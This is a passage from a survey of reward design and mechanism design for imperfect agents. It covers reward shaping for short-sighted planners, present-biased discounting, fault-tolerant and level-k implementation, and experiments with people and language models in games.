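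The wording of the rules can also matter. When GPT-4o-mini held a low number, it bluffed 8% of the time under the original description of the game and about two-thirds of the time under two plainer ones, although the payoffs were the same. Claude Haiku's rate stayed near 59% under all three. The cause is unclear, because the test used only ten games per model and description, and only the original description contained the word "bluff". But a designer who had fitted GPT-4o-mini's behaviour under one description would have predicted it badly under another.

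Some of the earlier estimates didn't reflect a language model's choices. For example, the first version of the study reported a λ of 1.10 for Kimi K2 in the prisoner's dilemma, but this mostly measured a software default. In 1,498 of its 1,920 moves, the model used up its word limit on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer, which the software recorded as a betrayal.

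## Should an agent with limited foresight be rewarded for the designer's own goal?

A designer who rewards a planning program for her own objective can get a poor result if the program looks only a few steps ahead. Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with a reward of 1 one step to its left and a reward of 10 three steps to its right. The task ends when it collects either reward, and the designer earns the same amount. If the agent looks two steps ahead, it sees only the reward of 1, so it goes left and the designer earns 1 instead of 10.

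Now suppose she adds a bonus of 2 in the cell two steps to the right. He compares 2 with 1 and goes right. After one step he sees the 10, and he continues until he reaches it. The designer earns 10 because she gave him a reward that differs from her own goal. The bonus does not reduce her payoff, since it is only a number in the program.

The right bonus depends on how many steps ahead the agent looks. If he looked one step ahead, he wouldn't notice a bonus two steps away, and the designer would have to put one in the next cell too. If he looked three steps ahead, he would go to the 10 without any help.

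### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this observation into a formal problem. Let h be the full history of what an agent does and what happens to him, and let U(h) be what that history is worth to the designer. The optimal reward function is

R* = argmax E[U(h) | the agent pursues R],

where the maximum runs over all the reward functions R that the designer could give him. The expectation covers chance events and, if the agent may face several environments, the choice of environment.

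If the agent plans exactly, the designer can do no better than to reward him for her own goal, U, because he will then choose the behaviour with the highest expected U. For any other agent, the best reward depends on his limitations as well as her goal.

Singh and colleagues tested this on a simulated animal that learns by trial and error on a 6×6 grid. Food is in one corner and water in another, and their positions vary from one life to the next. The animal's fitness, which corresponds to U, rises by 1 for each step it isn't hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the animal can't eat while it's thirsty.

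They compared 3,240 reward functions, each of which gives a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one gives −0.05 when the animal is hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it is only hungry, and a positive reward when it isn't hungry. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one also penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04. When the penalty was too large, some animals drank often but ate little.

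### Rewards that make up for a short planning horizon

Sorg, Singh and Lewis varied the planning depth directly in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010). Their agent is a simulated bird in a 3×3 grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer earns 1 for each worm. The bird could eat about once every 6.3 steps by taking the shortest routes.

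From the worst position, the bird has to look eight steps ahead to foresee a reward for eating. If it looks fewer steps ahead and no worm is within that range, every action seems worthless and it moves at random. Sorg and colleagues therefore added a reward for novelty, equal to 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The bird gets nothing for repeating an action it took one step ago, and 0.9 for repeating one it took ten steps ago.

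For each planning depth from 0 to 9, they searched for the best weights on eating and novelty, using runs of 10,000 steps. They then compared this adjusted reward with the designer's own reward over 200,000 steps, averaged over 200 trials. The adjusted reward did at least as well at every depth. It made no difference at depth 0, where the bird doesn't plan at all, or at depths of 8 and above, where it already plans perfectly. At depths 1 to 7 it helped a great deal, in some cases improving performance at least as much as two extra steps of planning would. With five actions to choose from, two extra steps multiply the number of possible plans by 25.

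In another experiment the bird plans far ahead but can't see the worm until it reaches it.

| What the bird pursues | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random moves) | 0.0060 |
| The designer's own reward | 0.0000086 |
| The best mixture of eating and novelty | 0.0745 |
| The designer's own reward, with a memory of where it has looked | 0.1153 |

When the bird is rewarded only for eating, which is all the designer cares about, it eats about 700 times less often than it would by moving at random. The best mixture of rewards gives novelty almost seven times the weight of eating, but the bird still eats about a third less than it could with a better memory.

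A reward tuned to one environment might fail in another. Sorg and colleagues tested this with a bird whose model of the world is wrong in certain places, because of a dark room in one grid and a strong fan in another. The best reward penalises the bird for visiting places where its predictions fail. In the windy grid, the bird earned 0.0806 per step with a reward tuned there, 0.0782 with one tuned in the dark-room grid, and 0.0335 with the designer's own reward. The two grids are small and similar, so this is only modest evidence that such rewards transfer.

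These searches require simulating many agent lifetimes. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, instead adjust the reward while the agent is acting, in whatever direction improves the designer's payoff.

### How a bonus can trap a better planner

In the corridor, the bonus of 2 works for an agent who looks two steps ahead. Suppose he can collect it every time he enters the cell, and his discount factor γ is 0.95. Once he is in the bonus cell, he takes the 10 on his next step, because stepping back and returning for another bonus is worth only 2 × 0.95 = 1.9.

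A full planner sees that he can step back and return for ever. This is worth

1.9 / (1 − 0.95²) = 19.5,

so he never takes the 10, and the designer earns nothing. Without the bonus he would have gone straight to it.

An agent who looks three steps ahead also gets stuck. From the bonus cell, he plans to step back, return and then take the 10, which is worth 1.9 + 9.0 = 10.9. When he returns, he makes the same plan, so he never takes the 10. If the designer upgraded her program from planning two steps ahead to planning three, she would therefore turn a useful bonus into a harmful one.

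### Shaping a reward without changing the best plan

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of bonus that can't cause this problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The agent receives the potential of each state as he enters it and pays it back when he leaves.

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short proof that this potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Over T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

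γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because the potential of every state in between is added once and subtracted once. If the task goes on for ever and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. If the task ends, the designer can set the potential of the final state to zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which is the same whatever the agent does, so shaping changes the total for every plan by the same amount.

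*Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) reports that Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that only bonuses of this form are guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. Another bonus may preserve it in a particular environment, but the designer would have to check.

To shape the reward in the corridor, the designer can set the potential of the bonus cell to 2 and every other potential to zero. Entering the cell then adds 1.9 to the agent's reward, and leaving it subtracts 2. At the start, an agent who looks two steps ahead values going right at 0.95 × 1.9 ≈ 1.8, which is more than the 1 on the left. Stepping out of the bonus cell and back in now loses him about 0.2, so no agent gains by going back and forth.

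Shaping changes what a short-sighted agent does, even though it doesn't change the best plan. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, explain why. When an agent counts rewards for only H steps, shaping adds the term γᴴΦ(s_H) to his total, which depends on the state he expects to reach at that point. He therefore behaves as if someone had given him a rough estimate of what each state he could reach by then is worth. Chess programs have long made up for limited foresight in the same way, by scoring the positions at which they stop searching.

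The agent needs to look only one step ahead if the potential of each state equals what an optimal planner could earn from there. In the corridor, these values are 9.025 at the start, 9.5 one step to the right and 10 in the next cell. Every step to the right then earns zero after shaping, while taking the reward on the left earns 1 − 9.025 = −8.025. A designer who knows these values has already solved the problem, but a rough potential, such as the 2 in the bonus cell, may be enough.

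Sorg and colleagues conclude that if short foresight is the agent's only limitation, no reward function can do better than the best potential. They also tested agents who make other errors. In one experiment, an agent crosses a 5×5 maze with eight pits, and each of his moves fails with probability 0.2. He estimates an action's value from only two random samples of its result, so he often misjudges the risk of falling. Unrestricted rewards did better than potentials at every planning depth, because they can correct errors along the whole path, whereas a potential affects only the value of where the path ends. Even potentials equal to the true values worked better when the agent looked one step ahead than when he looked three steps ahead, because each extra step added sampling errors.

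### Why shaping doesn't reduce noise

The entropy-regularised agent from the section on robust rewards plans all the way ahead but also values keeping his choices spread out. Shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to his expected reward from every policy and doesn't change any policy's entropy. The same policy therefore still has the highest sum of reward and entropy, so he makes the same mistakes as before.

The logit formula leads to the same conclusion. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, the state's potential. Like a flat salary, this shift does not affect logit choices.

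Shaping also doesn't protect against an agent who may follow any near-optimal policy. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), shaping shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, so a policy within ε of the best stays within ε of the best.

To make a full planner's choices less noisy, the designer has to widen the gaps between his options, for example by choosing an allocation with a larger margin. She can also scale up all the rewards, which *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says tends to make his behaviour less random.

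Shaping can still help an agent who is both noisy and short-sighted. Suppose the agent in the corridor looks two steps ahead and chooses between left and right by the logit formula with λ = 1. Without shaping, he sees 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so he goes right only 27% of the time. With the true values as potentials, right looks better by 8.025, so he almost always goes there. A full planner would see the same gap without shaping. The potentials therefore remove the mistakes caused by short foresight, but not those that a full planner with the same λ would make.

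An agent who is still learning is another exception. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the benefit of shaping depends on the agent's initial value estimates. Suppose a step towards the goal raises the potential from 10 to 10.2. With γ = 0.95, the shaping reward is 9.69 − 10 = −0.31, so a learner who expects zero from every action mistakes progress for a setback. If the designer subtracts 10 from every potential, the same step earns 0.19. The shift doesn't change which states the potential favours, but it lets the learner recognise progress from the start.

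### Agents who change their minds

An agent can look all the way ahead and still give too much weight to the present. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit afterwards has a reward of +30. The agent discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward t steps away by 1 + t.

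Before joining, he values the full plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining and exercising seems worthwhile. After he joins, the exercise is immediate and the benefit is one step away, so he now values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1 and would rather go home.

What he does depends on whether he foresees this. A naive agent joins and then doesn't exercise. A sophisticated agent knows that he wouldn't exercise, so he doesn't join. A resolute agent joins and exercises, as he originally planned. With exponential discounting, the constant γ used so far, all three would behave alike. Skalse and Abate cite a proof that only exponential discounting rules out such reversals. An agent who ignores everything beyond a fixed number of steps can therefore change his mind too, as the agent in the corridor did when he kept planning one more lap.

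A designer who wants the agent to exercise should pay for the exercise itself. Any payment above 1 when the agent exercises is enough for both the naive and the sophisticated agent. If she adds the money to the later benefit instead, she has to pay more than 2, because the agent counts only half of it when deciding. A discount on membership doesn't help, since neither agent would exercise after joining.

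The usual shaping formula fails with this agent because the potentials no longer cancel. At the start, he gives weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 to his first three rewards. The formula adds γ times the gym's potential to the first reward and subtracts the gym's potential from the second, so the two terms cancel only if γ = 1/2. For the next state the weights are 1/2 and 1/3, so γ would have to be 2/3. Skalse and Abate prove that the designer can still find a reward function that lowers the value of every action in a state by any chosen potential. But if the agent is naive or sophisticated, there is no simple formula, and she has to work backwards from the end of the particular task.

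It is also hard to learn what such an agent wants. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the behaviour of a logit agent with exponential discounting reveals his rewards, except for shaping and changes that leave each action's expected reward the same. Neither ambiguity matters to a designer who wants to know his best policy. But Skalse and Abate prove that if the agent discounts in another way, she may be unable to tell which policy would be best under exponential discounting, even with unlimited observations of his behaviour.

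### Designing environments for biased people

In *Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers*, Yu and Ho (2022) ask how a designer with a limited budget should influence an agent who is short-sighted or present-biased. They represent either bias by the weight the agent gives to a reward t steps away. A short-sighted agent ignores rewards after τ steps, and a present-biased agent divides the reward by 1 + kt. The agent's rewards may differ from the designer's.

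The designer can influence the agent in two ways. She can change his reward function in advance, for example by redesigning a website's badges, and he takes the new rewards into account when he plans. Or she can nudge him at the moment of choice with something he didn't expect, such as a coupon.

Yu and Ho prove that a designer who wrongly assumes that the agent plans perfectly may earn an arbitrarily small fraction of what she could have. In the corridor, for example, she would see no reason to add a bonus and would earn 1 instead of 10. If the distant reward were 1,000, she would still earn only 1.

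Finding the best design is NP-hard with either method. To choose a reward function, Yu and Ho replace the agent's exact choices with logit ones, so that its behaviour changes smoothly with the rewards, and then adjust the rewards in small steps that improve the design. The logit agent's behaviour quickly approaches the exact agent's as the precision rises, but the search can still stop at a design that isn't the best.

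Nudges are much easier to design if the agent breaks ties in the designer's favour. The smallest nudge that gets him to take an action then equals the value he thinks he would lose by taking it. In the corridor, an offer of 1 for stepping right is enough. The designer can calculate the size of every nudge in advance and, if she has to meet the budget only on average, use a linear program to choose which ones to offer. These amounts leave the agent exactly indifferent, so she would have to offer more to an agent who makes random errors.

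In simulations on 1,000 random 10×10 grids, both methods raised the designer's payoff, and larger budgets raised it further. She generally needed a larger budget when the agent's goals conflicted with hers. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) addresses a related problem, in which the designer changes an environment to help an observer work out which goal an imperfect agent is pursuing.

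Yu and Ho then recruited 300 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker played six navigation games on a 10×10 grid for $0.50 plus a bonus that depended on the rewards they collected. The designer's payoff was the same as the worker's. To make the workers short-sighted, Yu and Ho showed them only the rewards within one, two or three steps. One group played the original games, another saw modified rewards, and a third received messages offering a bonus for moving in a certain direction.

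| | Original game | Modified rewards | Nudges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain in points | – | 142.9 | 119.2 |
| Cost in points | – | 73.7 | 50.3 |
| Moves that match a short-sighted planner | 53.8% | 54.2% | 68.7% |
| Moves that match a perfect planner | 33.2% | 36.9% | 45.9% |

After subtracting the points spent, both methods gained about 69 points. Nudges returned more per point spent, but the designer has to spend those points again for every worker, while one change to the reward function may work for many workers.

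The short-sighted model predicted little more than half of the moves in the original games, yet designs based on it still worked. The designer had an unusual advantage because the experimenters chose how far ahead each worker could see. Outside the laboratory she would have to estimate this, and the corridor example shows that an error of one step can make a bonus useless or harmful. Yu and Ho suggest that workers followed the model more closely when nudged because the message itself gave them information, so some of the benefit may have come from the advice rather than the money.

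## What changes when several imperfect agents respond to one set of rules?

The workers in Yu and Ho's games each played alone, so a bad move affected only the worker who made it. When several agents respond to the same rules, one agent's mistakes also change what is best for the others. In the shared project described earlier, this helped, because the chance that a colleague would work by mistake ruled out the equilibrium in which both shirk. But this effect can also lead agents to behave very differently from what the designer planned.

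### How errors compound in the traveller's dilemma

In the traveller's dilemma, described earlier, two people claiming for lost luggage both receive the lower of their claims, and the higher claimant pays the lower one a reward R. Nash equilibrium predicts the minimum claim, because if both players made the same higher claim, either could gain by claiming one cent less. Vecon Lab's *Traveler's Dilemma Game* (2025), a guide to a classroom version, notes that this prediction doesn't depend on R.

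In *Anomalous Behavior in a Traveler's Dilemma?*, Capra, Goeree and colleagues (1999) tested the prediction on students, who played ten rounds with randomly chosen partners and had to claim at least 80 cents. When R was 50, the average claim was close to 80. When R was 10, the average began at about 180 and moved further from the prediction with practice, reaching 186 in the last five rounds.

To see why R matters, suppose a player considers raising his claim from x to x + 1. He gains a cent if his partner is claiming more than x. But if his partner is claiming x or x + 1, he loses all or part of his advantage. The change in his expected payoff is

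P(partner claims more than x) − R × (p(x) + p(x + 1)),

where p(x) is the probability that his partner claims exactly x. Against a partner who picks at random from 80 to 200, raising the claim pays until it reaches about 200 − 2R, which is 180 when R is 10 and 100 when R is 50. A partner who also works this out will claim a lot when R is small, which is a reason to claim a lot oneself.

The table shows how much of the effect comes from this interaction, assuming logit players with λ = 0.1, payoffs in cents, and whole-cent claims from 80 to 200.

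| Penalty R | Average claim if only this player is noisy and his partner always claims 80 | Average claim in the logit QRE, where both are noisy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 139 | 173 |
| 25 | 135 | 137 |
| 50 | 107 | 97 |

With a small penalty, each player's errors give the other a reason to claim more, and the average claim rises by 34 cents. With a large penalty, the interaction reduces errors. Against a partner who always claims 80, a claim of 190 is no worse than a claim of 90, so mistakes spread evenly over the whole range. When the partner also makes errors, a claim of 90 sometimes wins the reward and 190 hardly ever does, so mistakes cluster near the bottom of the range.

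The students' claims responded to R more strongly than these averages do. Level-k reasoning could explain the high claims at the start, since a level-1 player who expects a random partner claims about 180. *Three Essays in Behavioural and Experimental Economics* (2022) includes an experiment that varied both the reward and the limits on claims, and found that players differ in how many steps they reason. But each further step of reasoning lowers the claim by about a cent, so deeper reasoning can't explain why claims rose with practice.

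The interaction between players may also matter less than the logit model implies. *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma* describes a test that varied the two players' penalties separately. Changing only a player's own penalty affected claims as much as changing both. But the other player's penalty did affect claims when the player's own was low.

The size of the penalty, R, doesn't matter to a designer in the exact model, but it is decisive in practice. The Nash prediction is that the airline pays the pair 160 cents at any R. In the logit equilibrium, it pays about 330 cents when R is 10 and 170 when R is 50. The larger penalty costs the airline nothing, because one traveller pays it to the other.

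### When a few agents may do anything

The airline knows which outcome it wants, but in many problems the right outcome depends on preferences that only the agents know, such as which of several projects a committee likes best. The designer then chooses a mechanism, which specifies the messages agents can send and the outcome that follows from each combination. She wants the agents' equilibrium messages to produce the right outcome whatever their preferences are, which economists call implementation.

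*Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz, 2002) allows up to k of the n agents to behave in any way, through error, malice or preferences that nobody else understands. The designer and the other agents know k but not who the faulty agents are. In a k-fault-tolerant equilibrium, each agent's message is a best response even if up to k of the others deviate from the equilibrium in any way. With k = 0 this is Nash equilibrium, and with k = n − 1 each agent's message must be a dominant strategy, at least as good as any other whatever everyone else does.

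Eliaz shows that even dominant strategies don't guarantee the right outcome when someone makes a mistake. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. Suppose three bidders value an object at 10, 8 and 3, and the third bids 12 by mistake. He wins, pays 10 and loses 7. The other two have no reason to bid differently, but the object goes to the person who values it least. Eliaz therefore also requires the outcome to stay right when any k agents depart from the equilibrium.

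His main condition, k-monotonicity, applies when preferences change and the rule drops an outcome it used to choose. If the rule stops choosing a park, for example, there must be some alternative, say a library, that at least k + 1 agents liked no better than the park before the change and that at least one of them now prefers. Some mechanism implements the rule if the rule meets this condition and chooses any outcome that at least n − 1 agents rank first, and if k is below n/2 − 1. The result therefore needs a group of at least five to allow for one unpredictable agent, and at least seven to allow for two.

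The number k + 1 comes from the mechanism used in the proof. Each agent reports everyone's preferences and names an outcome. If at least n − k agents agree on a report and a suitable outcome, that outcome is chosen, so k faulty agents can't change it. A group of exactly k + 1 dissenters, which must include at least one reliable agent, can replace it, but only with an alternative that none of them would prefer if the majority's report were true. A reliable agent therefore gains nothing by joining the dissenters when that report is true, while k-monotonicity ensures that someone could gain when it is false.

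Eliaz finds that this condition rules out dictatorship, where one agent's favourite always wins, because the dictator may be faulty, although ordinary Nash implementation allows dictatorship. Competitive market allocations meet the condition, with some technical restrictions. But his mechanism can have bad Nash equilibria if the agents all believe that nobody is faulty, and a mechanism built for k faulty agents may fail if the agents know that at most k − 1 can be faulty. His mechanism's last resort for wider disagreements is also awkward, since whoever names the largest number chooses the outcome. *Direct Implementation* studies a simpler mechanism and finds that fault tolerance leaves truth-telling as the only prediction when there are at least five agents, all of whom dislike telling white lies.

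### When every agent errs a little

In a logit QRE, every agent sometimes errs, but he is less likely to make errors that lower his payoff more. In *To err is human*, Tumennasan (2013) asks which rules a designer can implement as λ goes to infinity and the errors disappear. To keep the result from depending on how payoffs are measured, he requires each desired outcome to have a strict equilibrium, in which any agent who changed his message would be worse off. A strict equilibrium survives sufficiently small noise, but one that leaves agents indifferent may not. In one of his three-player examples, whether such an equilibrium survives depends on whether a single player's payoffs are doubled.

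He shows that any rule the designer can implement in this way meets two conditions. First, the rule never chooses an agent's worst possible outcome, because that agent couldn't lose by changing his message and the equilibrium wouldn't be strict. Second, if the rule drops an outcome after preferences change, some agent must have found an alternative strictly worse than that outcome before the change and at least as good after it. This condition is called quasimonotonicity. With three or more agents, the two conditions are also sufficient if each agent's worst outcomes don't change with preferences.

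Noise can even help the designer. Tumennasan gives an example of a rule that no mechanism can implement in Nash equilibrium but that one can implement with vanishing logit noise. In his mechanism, each agent names an outcome, gives two descriptions of everyone's preferences, and adds a 0 or a 1. If an agent's two descriptions differ, the digit doesn't affect the outcome. A noisy agent then chooses 0 and 1 equally often, so no unwanted equilibrium can have an agent always sending the same message of this kind.

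These results don't show how well the mechanism works at a realistic λ. Every message then has some chance of being sent, so no mechanism can always produce the right outcome unless that outcome is always the same. If the designer doesn't know λ, she can't guarantee being right more than half the time, because λ might be 0. At λ = 0 the agents' messages don't depend on their preferences, so if two situations call for different outcomes, the mechanism must be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

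Large sets of messages add to the difficulty. With three outcomes and ten possible descriptions of preferences, Tumennasan's mechanism has 3 × 10 × 10 × 2 = 600 messages. If one message is better than all the others by d, a logit agent needs a λd of about 8.6 to send it 90% of the time, compared with 2.2 when there are only two messages. The gap arises partly because the logit model treats every listed action as a separate chance to err. Gui and Taşkesen's optimistic-beliefs model can avoid some of these errors, but they use it to predict play in given games, not to design rules.

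### When agents underestimate each other

Level-k agents misjudge what others will do, but they don't make random mistakes. A double auction shows how much this can matter. A buyer names a bid and a seller names an ask, and if the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the average of the two. The buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A level-1 trader expects the other side to name a random price, and a level-2 trader expects to meet a level-1 trader. *Level-k Mechanism Design* (de Clippel, Saran and Serrano, 2019) gives the strategies below, and *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015, revised 2021) gives the equilibrium. The remaining figures follow from these.

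| Traders | Chance of trade | Average total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both level 1 | 12.5% | 0.083 |
| One of each | 22% | 0.123 |
| Both level 2 | 34% | 0.153 |
| Both play the equilibrium | 28% | 0.141 |
| Trade whenever value exceeds cost | 50% | 0.167 |

Two level-1 traders miss most of the worthwhile trades because each holds out for a price that only a random opponent would give. Two level-2 traders do better than equilibrium play because each expects the other to be stubborn and concedes more. A designer who could choose her traders' level could therefore do better than the equilibrium.

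A designer usually can't avoid the standard incentive constraint by exploiting agents' limited reasoning. De Clippel and colleagues look for mechanisms that produce the same planned outcome for every mixture of levels of reasoning from 1 up to some limit of at least 2. They prove that such a mechanism exists only if the plan gives no agent a gain from imitating someone with different preferences when the others are truthful. If the imitation could change the outcome, it must leave the agent strictly worse off.

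The proof uses a level-2 buyer who best-responds to a level-1 seller. He gets the outcome planned for his true value if he acts on it, and the outcome planned for another value if he copies a buyer who has that value. Copying can't be better, because acting on his true value is already his best response. The argument doesn't depend on how level-0 agents behave, so it holds whatever the others imagine that behaviour to be.

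The double auction avoids this constraint only because its outcome depends on the traders' levels. For example, when both traders are at level 1, a buyer with a value of 0.5 bids 1/3 and gains nothing, because a level-1 seller never asks for less than 1/3. The buyer would gain by bidding as if his value were 0.75, but he doesn't realise this because he expects asks to be random.

Crawford considers mechanisms in which traders report their values and telling the truth is best for each trader given his level of strategic reasoning. If the designer can observe these levels, she can tailor the mechanism to the traders' mistaken beliefs. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result, that voluntary trade between a buyer and a seller with private values can't always be efficient, then no longer holds in every case. If she can't observe the levels, the best mechanism is usually a posted price that each trader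 accepts or refuses, under which honest answers are best at every level.

In the uniform example, a posted price of 0.5 produces trade 25% of the time and an average gain of 0.125, compared with 0.141 in the double auction's equilibrium. The designer gives up 11% of the gain so that she doesn't have to know how the traders reason. If both traders are at level 1, the average gain is 50% higher with the posted price than with the double auction.

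### Do the level-k results disagree?

Different assumptions about naive, level-0 agents explain part of the difference between these papers. Crawford assumes that other agents expect them to report at random. *Mechanism Design with Bounded Depth of Reasoning and Small Modeling Mistakes* (de Clippel, Saran and Serrano, 2014) assumes they are truthful. If the incentive constraints hold strictly, level-1 agents who expect truthful reports are also truthful, as are agents at every higher level, so the designer can simply ask agents for their reports.

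If naive agents report at random, a level-1 agent may gain by lying, because random reports needn't resemble real ones. When values are uniformly distributed, the two do resemble each other, and Crawford finds that the classical mechanism in which traders report their values is still the best of those that make honesty optimal, whatever the mixture of levels.

For other distributions, de Clippel and colleagues construct a mechanism in which each agent submits a report and a number from −1 to 1. An agent who expects the others to pick their numbers at random must send exactly zero to be sure that the designer will use his report. He also expects her to replace the others' reports with random draws from the true distribution, so he faces the same choice as he would among truthful agents. This works in theory for independent private values and outcomes that vary continuously with them, but it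 is demanding for agents who reason only a step or two ahead.

The assumption about naive agents therefore affects which mechanism works. De Clippel and colleagues' theorem allows any naive behaviour, so this assumption doesn't explain why Crawford's designer can sometimes do better than the classical limits. They attribute this to traders who all share a level, or to outcomes that vary with the level.

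Kneeland (2017), in *Mechanism design with level-k types*, is more optimistic, concluding that efficient trade between a buyer and a seller is always possible under level-k implementation. The results are compatible, probably because efficiency determines who gets the object but leaves the price open, so payments can differ between levels. De Clippel and colleagues' theorem fixes the whole outcome, including the price.

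### Which familiar rules survive?

| Work | How agents go wrong | What the rule must satisfy | What the designer relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliaz | Up to k do anything | k-monotonicity, and no single agent can veto | A correct limit k |
| Tumennasan | All err, but almost never | Quasimonotonicity, and never anyone's worst outcome | A very high λ |
| de Clippel and colleagues | All misjudge others' reasoning | Incentive constraints, mostly strict | The same outcome at every level |
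| Crawford | All misjudge others' reasoning | Honesty is best at each trader's level | Known levels, or a rule that suits them all |

A second-price auction works at every level above 0, because a bidder's best bid doesn't depend on what he expects others to do. It fails Eliaz's test, as the bidder who offered 12 showed. Crawford reports that a first-price auction, where the winner pays his own bid, raises more money than a second-price auction when most bidders are at level 1. Myerson's optimal auction with a reserve price meets de Clippel and colleagues' condition.

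The posted price also works at every level, but it gives weak protection against random errors. Suppose a buyer and a seller would each gain 1 from trading at the posted price, and both follow the logit formula with λ = 1. Accepting is a dominant strategy for each. If the other were certain to accept, each would accept 73% of the time. But a trader's answer makes no difference when the other refuses, so his expected gain from accepting equals the chance that the other accepts. In equilibrium, each accepts 66% of the time, and they trade only 43% of the time. Even when an agent has a dominant strategy, other agents' errors can reduce his gain from following it and so make him more likely to err.

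The designer can recover some of these trades by asking the buyer first and the seller only if the buyer accepts. The seller's answer then always determines whether they trade, so he accepts 73% of the time when asked. The buyer anticipates this and accepts 67.5% of the time, so they trade 49% of the time. Two agents who chose perfectly would trade whichever one she asked first.

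## What happens when these designs are tested on people?

A model of imperfect choice can predict people's decisions better than exact theory does without earning the designer any more. Suppose the workers in the work-or-shirk example follow the logit formula with λ = 5. At a payment of 10, exact theory predicts that all of them work, and the logit model predicts that all but 1 in 22,000 do, so the better model doesn't help a designer who pays 10. The predictions differ sharply only near a payment of 5, where workers are almost indifferent.

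To test whether using a model makes the designer more money, researchers have to offer people both the design it recommends and a rival model's design, then compare what the designer earns. Experiments on employment contracts have mostly tested models' predictions, while experiments with guards and attackers have tested both the predictions and the recommended designs.

### Contracts for hidden effort

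Erlei and Schenk-Mathes ran six treatments of a standard hidden-action experiment in *Bounded Rationality in Principal-Agent Relationships*. All six had the same Nash equilibria, so exact theory predicted the same behaviour in each. People behaved differently across treatments in the early periods. These differences had mostly disappeared by the final periods, but behaviour didn't match the equilibria in any treatment or period.

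The logit equilibrium came much closer to the data. Erlei and Schenk-Mathes used the version for games with several moves. It can predict different behavior in treatments that have the same Nash equilibria, because it accounts for how much a player loses from each mistake. They found that adding social preferences, such as a dislike of unequal payoffs, did not explain the data any better.

The model failed to explain the designers' choices. Some designers seemed to pick focal contract terms, which stand out for reasons other than profit. A logit designer favours an offer only if it pays well, so the model gives no reason to expect offers to cluster on focal terms.

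The 2012 working-paper version of *Bounded Rationality in Principal-Agent Relationships* comes closest to testing a design. In it, Erlei and Schenk-Mathes found that the most profitable contracts under the logit model were close to those they derived from regressions. But this compares two calculations, and a new group of agents might have responded differently.

Keser and Willinger (2000), in *Principals' principles when agents' actions are hidden*, also found that designers departed from theory more than agents did. Agents tended to choose the action with the highest expected profit. Designers paid at least as much for the better outcome as for the worse one, avoided contracts under which the agent might lose money, and kept at least half of the profit for themselves.

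The best contract for a perfect chooser in the work-or-shirk example breaks the second of these rules. It pays 5 on success and nothing on failure, so a worker who tries and fails loses 2. To prevent that loss, a designer would have to pay 2 on failure and 7 on success, and her profit would fall from 12 to 10. Keser and Willinger (2007), in *Theories of behavior in principal-agent relationships with hidden action*, compared standard theory with a "fair-offer" theory built on such principles.

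Designers might also make generous offers because they expect the agent to make mistakes. With λ = 5, the best contract pays 6.3 on success but still nothing on failure. A designer who guards against errors widens the gap between the two payments, whereas one who wants to protect the agent from losses raises both. Researchers can therefore learn more about designers' motives from the failure payment than from the total payment.

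Exact theory does better in some experiments. In *Hidden Action and Outcome Contractibility*, Hoppe and Schmitz ran a one-shot experiment in which 754 participants negotiated their own contracts. As theory predicts, hidden effort depended crucially on whether the contract could tie pay to the outcome. When participants couldn't communicate, they typically avoided gift exchange, in which the designer pays a generous wage and hopes for effort in return.

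Social preferences may matter more when the agent has private information. Hoppe and Schmitz studied this situation in another experiment, with 720 participants. The designers' social preferences had little influence on their offers, but designers expected the agents' social preferences to affect the agents' responses. The finding that such preferences add nothing to the logit model may therefore hold only for hidden-action games like the one Erlei and Schenk-Mathes used.

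A mechanism that works perfectly for fully rational agents can even do harm when people use it. In the holdup problem, one firm hesitates to invest in a relationship because its partner could later capture the return through bargaining. Erlei and Ross, in *Bounded Rationality As an Essential Ingredient of the Holdup Problem*, tested a simplified version of a mechanism that completely solves this problem if everyone is perfectly rational. The simplified version made economic performance worse. The logit equilibrium reproduced the main features of participants' behavior, so a designer who had calculated it beforehand might have foreseen this result.

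### Guards, gates and attackers

Tests of security schedules go further, because researchers can give the same attackers several schedules and compare the defender's payoffs. *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) uses a game modelled on Los Angeles International Airport, which has eight terminals. In the game, three guards protect eight gates. For each gate, the player sees the chance that a guard is there, the reward for getting in and the penalty for getting caught, and then picks one gate to attack.

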